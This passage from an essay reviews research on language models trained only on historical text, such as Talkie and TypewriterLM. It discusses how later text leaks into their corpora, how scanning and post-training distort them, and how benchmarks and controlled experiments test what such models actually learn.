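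The twin makes differences easier to interpret. If a researcher compared Talkie with GPT-5.5 and found that only one of them associated Brazil with danger, the cause could be the models' sizes, designs, post-training or training text. A difference between Talkie and its twin could come only from the training text or chance. Chance matters because the team trained only one copy of each model, and Yahia and colleagues found large gaps between copies of a small model that differed only in random seed.

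But the two corpora differ in more than their dates. Talkie's consists mostly of printed works that editors selected and machines later scanned, while the twin's consists of web pages. If Talkie linked Brazil with danger less strongly than its twin did, the reason might be that Brazil's reputation has worsened since 1930, or that books have always mentioned crime less than web pages do. A third model, trained on modern books, newspapers and court decisions with scanning errors added, would help separate these explanations.

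The twin is also a base model, according to talkie-lm, the team's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so it is a fair comparison for the base version of Talkie but not for the conversational version.

### Keeping later text out

The design depends on the corpus really ending when the researcher says it does. One check is to measure how improbable a model makes descriptions of events from different years:

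bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

A byte is roughly one letter. If a description has 100 letters and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰, the result is 1.2 bits per byte. A higher number means the model has learned less that helps it predict the text. Levine and colleagues measured this for descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's numbers rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

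In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) added a test of recall. They had trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and kept the 1,744 that a modern model could explain and date. They then asked several historical models what each event was and when it happened, and used the modern model to mark the answers. The table shows the percentage of events about which each model gave correct information and, in brackets, the percentage for which it also gave the right year.

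| Model | End of corpus | Events before the end (%) | Events after the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3 (34.5) | 0.9 (0.0) |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3 (6.2) | 0.6 (0.1) |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5 (5.6) | 0.2 (0.0) |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 0.5 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

TimeCapsule, the smallest of the four, produced no correct information about later events, but it produced almost none about earlier ones either. A low figure in the last column is therefore weak evidence that a corpus contains no later text. TypewriterLM recalls only a fifth of the earlier events its corpus could have covered, so it could have been trained on a fair amount of later text without being able to recall it.

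Both larger models have given answers that exposed leaks of later text into their training data. Talkie's developers had filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, yet the model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter through wrong catalogue dates, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running series. The library's catalogue could date a whole series by its first volume, so it could give a volume from the 1960s a date before 1914.

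Dating books is even harder when they carry no publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted to train a model on Chinese books composed before 1840. He at first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus contained little text from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, but thousands of mentions of emperors who reigned after 1850.

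Liu then used a modern language model to date most of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs containing certain later names. A search for other signs of late writing still found at least four books probably written after 1840, as well as notes from 1914 and 1921.

Liu also trained three small models with the same design and number of training steps on corpora with different coverage. Two of the corpora differed in whether they included later court records. Relative to a modern model, events after 1840 were 33% harder to predict than earlier events for the model trained without those records, and 16% harder for the model trained with them. The gap between the two models opened in the 1820s, when the extra records begin. This comparison is better controlled than the one between Talkie and its twin, because the two models' training texts come from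 similar sources and have similar errors.

In the predictability test, the rise for Liu's main model began before 1840 because most of the model's later material came from court chronicles that stop in 1820. None of the tests on the model revealed the late books that Liu had already found in the corpus, so a historical model can pass these tests even when its training data includes later text.

### Scanners, judges and libraries

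Nearly everything written before 1931 must be scanned before a model can train on it. Levine and colleagues compared models trained on different transcriptions of the same historical texts. A model trained on transcriptions from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI software transcribes more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts.

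Conventional software struggles with complicated layouts and dirty pages, so it probably damages the text of a cheap newspaper with narrow columns more than that of a well-printed book. A historical model may therefore learn least from some of the texts that were most popular with ordinary people.

Post-training can bring modern judgement into a model even when its corpus contains no modern text. Without post-training, though, Talkie gave correct information about only 9% of the earlier events in Luo and colleagues' test, compared with 53% after it. To avoid modern examples, Levine and colleagues first used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias to show Talkie how to answer. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies, and finished with conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, a smaller version of Talkie wrote in lists,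 like a modern web article. A balanced answer from Talkie about working wives could therefore reflect attitudes in 1930 or Claude's influence.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing the answers in their training examples to contain only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still helped to select the answers and write some of the questions. Their model, TypewriterLM, is smaller than Talkie and was trained on less text, so we can't tell how much of its poorer recall is due to the stricter method.

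Dating documents carefully cannot recover what people never wrote down or libraries never kept. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from Harvard's library. For TimeCapsule, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, collected 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875. Most are British, and 37% are parliamentary or legal. The collection contains "he", "him" and "his" five times as often as "she" and "her".

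Grigorian and Yaghoobian kept this imbalance on purpose, because correcting it would hide the inequality they want to study. That makes sense for a study of print but is less helpful for a study of Victorians, about half of whom were women. A model built from such libraries would also reflect British and American writers' views of Brazil, with hardly anything from Brazilians.

### Whether a model speaks for its period

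TimeCapsule, with 1.2 billion parameters, can produce fairly convincing Victorian prose. Two English scholars tried to tell ten genuine paragraphs from ten generated ones. Each mistook four or five of the genuine paragraphs for machine-written ones (about 40%, according to the paper's abstract). One judged a passage by Dickens to be machine-written because it contained the phrase "brick-and-mortar", which he thought dated from the 1990s.

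Two readers and ten genuine paragraphs are too few to establish what Grigorian and Yaghoobian call a crisis of authenticity. One scholar recognised every generated paragraph, while the other did little better than guessing overall, and people who expect fakes may reject real ones. One generated paragraph passed because it was "Boring as hell", and passing as Victorian is weak evidence that a model can show how Victorians thought.

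The two researchers also look for meaning in the model's mistakes. When given the word "computer", TimeCapsule described an enlarged lung, which they explain through a chain of associations from calculation to vital statistics to disease. But a reader could probably find such a chain for almost any output. Researchers could test this by asking readers to explain a mix of real continuations and ones randomly swapped between prompts, then checking whether the real ones are easier to explain.

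Their measurements of word meanings have a similar weakness. They report that "time" lies 2.1 times as far towards "factory" in TimeCapsule as in BERT, a modern model. But the two models have different designs, and a raw score can be larger simply because one model's vectors are longer. Researchers who compare word embeddings decade by decade use the same design throughout.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies who should be answering. One asks how Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician, nationalist and historian, would have described the British politician Macaulay's role in bringing Western education to India. Basu's real answer, from 1922, emphasises that Indians had founded a college long before Macaulay's intervention. One of the wrong answers is from a colonial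 government report of 1882 and credits Macaulay.

When the researchers could read a model's probabilities, they scored it by how often the genuine answer was more probable than the wrong ones.

| Model | Filling gaps in a text (%) | Writing in a given context (%) | Knowledge and inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

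Talkie led in every column, and comparison with its twin links that lead to the training text rather than to the model's size or design. But each question had three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would score roughly 13 to 25%, and Talkie's 24.9% on the writing questions is within that range. Modern models can do worse than guessing because they give higher probabilities to modern-sounding answers, so some of Talkie's lead reflects style rather than views. Luo and colleagues found a similar effect when they rewrote a common-sense test in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of GPT-2 XL, an early model trained on modern text, fell from 48% to 41%.

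In the second method, the models answered freely, and Claude models compared these answers with the real ones. A separate program estimated when each answer seemed to have been written.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing in a given context | Knowledge | Average error in date (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, post-trained | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

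The newest commercial models, whose training data extends well past 1930, were far better at imitating the period than Talkie, which had trouble following the instructions. On the writing questions, they still scored below the 90 that real writers' answers would average. Underwood and colleagues note that the models caricature the past, using "thee" and "thou" too often and making women unusually pious.

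A model can also score high without the right point of view. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct questions with contexts taken from other questions, its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The right context helped, but the model got most of its score without it.

For research, a model's probabilities matter more than a single good answer. Underwood and colleagues would like to see how the year, country and genre in the prompt change the probability a model assigns to advice from a 1910 conduct book. They judge that no model they tested is reliable enough for this yet.

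*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used Talkie to study people living now. The researchers assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. For example, participants guessed how the model would complete a sentence about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. Before and after the exercise, they rated how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

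At first, both groups thought people a century ago cared more about these values than people today. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for people 100 years ago then fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who had talked with Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among the others. Ratings for people today hardly changed.

The experiment shows that talking with Talkie can change how people see the past, but a caricature of 1930 might have the same effect. Participants often asked Talkie about race and women's rights, so they may have rated the past lower because of those answers rather than because of anything about kindness or honesty. They also knew they were talking with a historical model, and GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in size and style. Yakura and colleagues suggest Talkie's twin as a closer comparison, though it would first need post-training for conversation.

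In 2024, Varnum and fellow behavioural scientists hoped that these models would recover the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the old texts, which would let psychologists question populations that no longer exist. Underwood and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Thierry Poibeau, caution that a model of texts may not be a model of their writers' minds. Grigorian and Yaghoobian likewise say that TimeCapsule is not a proxy for Victorian consciousness.

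The caution seems right as a starting point. People write for an audience and leave out what everyone takes for granted, and a blend of all their texts may match nobody's views. But some claims about past minds can be tested. A researcher could give Talkie the list of traits from the 1933 survey in which Princeton undergraduates described Chinese people, and compare its choices with theirs. A match would suggest that the training text had preserved the students' attitude, since Talkie could not have copied it from the survey unless later text had leaked in. The opinion polls behind Yakura and colleagues' sentences, the earliest from 1936, could be used the same way. Historians would most want a model for attitudes that nobody measured, but those can't be checked like this.

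### Planets without gravity

When a corpus describes a real society, researchers can't easily tell whether a model has learned how the society works or only what people tend to write about it. If they generate the data from rules they set themselves, they can check what the model has learned against those rules. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences of positions. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

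To find out whether the model had learned the mechanics, they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. In one sample of solar systems, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. Five samples gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

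This comparison is somewhat unfair. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions gave the first model little information about that mass, which the formula includes, while the comparison model received it directly. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the force predictions were also poor for our own solar system, even though the positions alone show the direction in which the sun pulls each planet.

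The results were similar for the board game Othello. Models trained on millions of games nearly always chose legal moves. Yet when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but the legal moves right. It seems to have kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

Vafa and colleagues also gave models small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and measured whether a model gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board. A transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 0.70 out of 1 after training on games and 0.71 without that training. The other four designs improved on this measure after training, but all five became worse at telling different boards apart.

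In the same way, a language model could predict very accurately what people write about crime in Brazil without having learned what causes crime there. The model might be a good summary of that writing, but it would be a poor basis for predicting what would happen if Brazil doubled its police force.

### Squares missing from a map

A researcher who controls the training data can also withhold part of it and test whether the model can infer the missing part. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for Los Angeles and London in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. They extracted more than 220,000 short descriptions of places in each city from Airbnb listings, such as "Five-minute walk from the beach". They then divided the cities into squares, about 550 metres across in Los Angeles and 1.2 kilometres in London, and withheld a random 20% of the squares.

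They then trained three existing models further to describe a place from its location. They gave the location either as coordinates written in digits or as a spatial code, a list of 144 numbers designed to preserve how places relate in space. They tested memory on places in the training squares and generalisation on places in the withheld squares. The table shows how similar in meaning GPT-OSS's descriptions of places in Los Angeles were to real ones, with 1 being a perfect match.

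| Method | Training squares | Withheld squares |
|---|---|---|
| Random description from the training data | 0.441 | not reported |
| Descriptions of the four nearest training places | not reported | 0.521 |
| Coordinates in digits | 0.558 | 0.533 |
| Spatial code | 0.556 | 0.552 |

Digits gave slightly better results for memory but clearly worse results for the withheld squares. The other two models showed much the same pattern, with smaller differences. A researcher who tested only places from the training data would have chosen digits and overestimated how much the model had learned about the city.

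The test is still fairly easy. Most withheld squares have training squares next to them, so the model had to fill small gaps rather than describe an unknown district. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did much worse when a whole borough of New York was left out. The models' pretraining data also included text about both cities. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned little about the cities from it, because they scored low before the extra training. GPT-OSS scored 0.405 at that stage, lower than a random description. But descriptions also score higher when they read like an Airbnb host's, a style the model had not yet learned.

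A researcher could study reputations by training a small model from scratch on text about invented countries. A program would give each country a murder rate and, independently, a reputation, so that some safe countries would sound frightening. It would then write crime reports based on the murder rates, and travel warnings and film plots based on the reputations. Where the two conflicted, the country the model chose as safer would show which kind of text had more influence, and the researcher could vary the number of reports and warnings to see when the choice changed. National income could not be a confounder, because the invented countries would have none. The text would be far simpler than what people write, so the experiment could show how a model weighs facts against reputation, but not which of them led GPT-4o-mini to its answer about Germany and Brazil.
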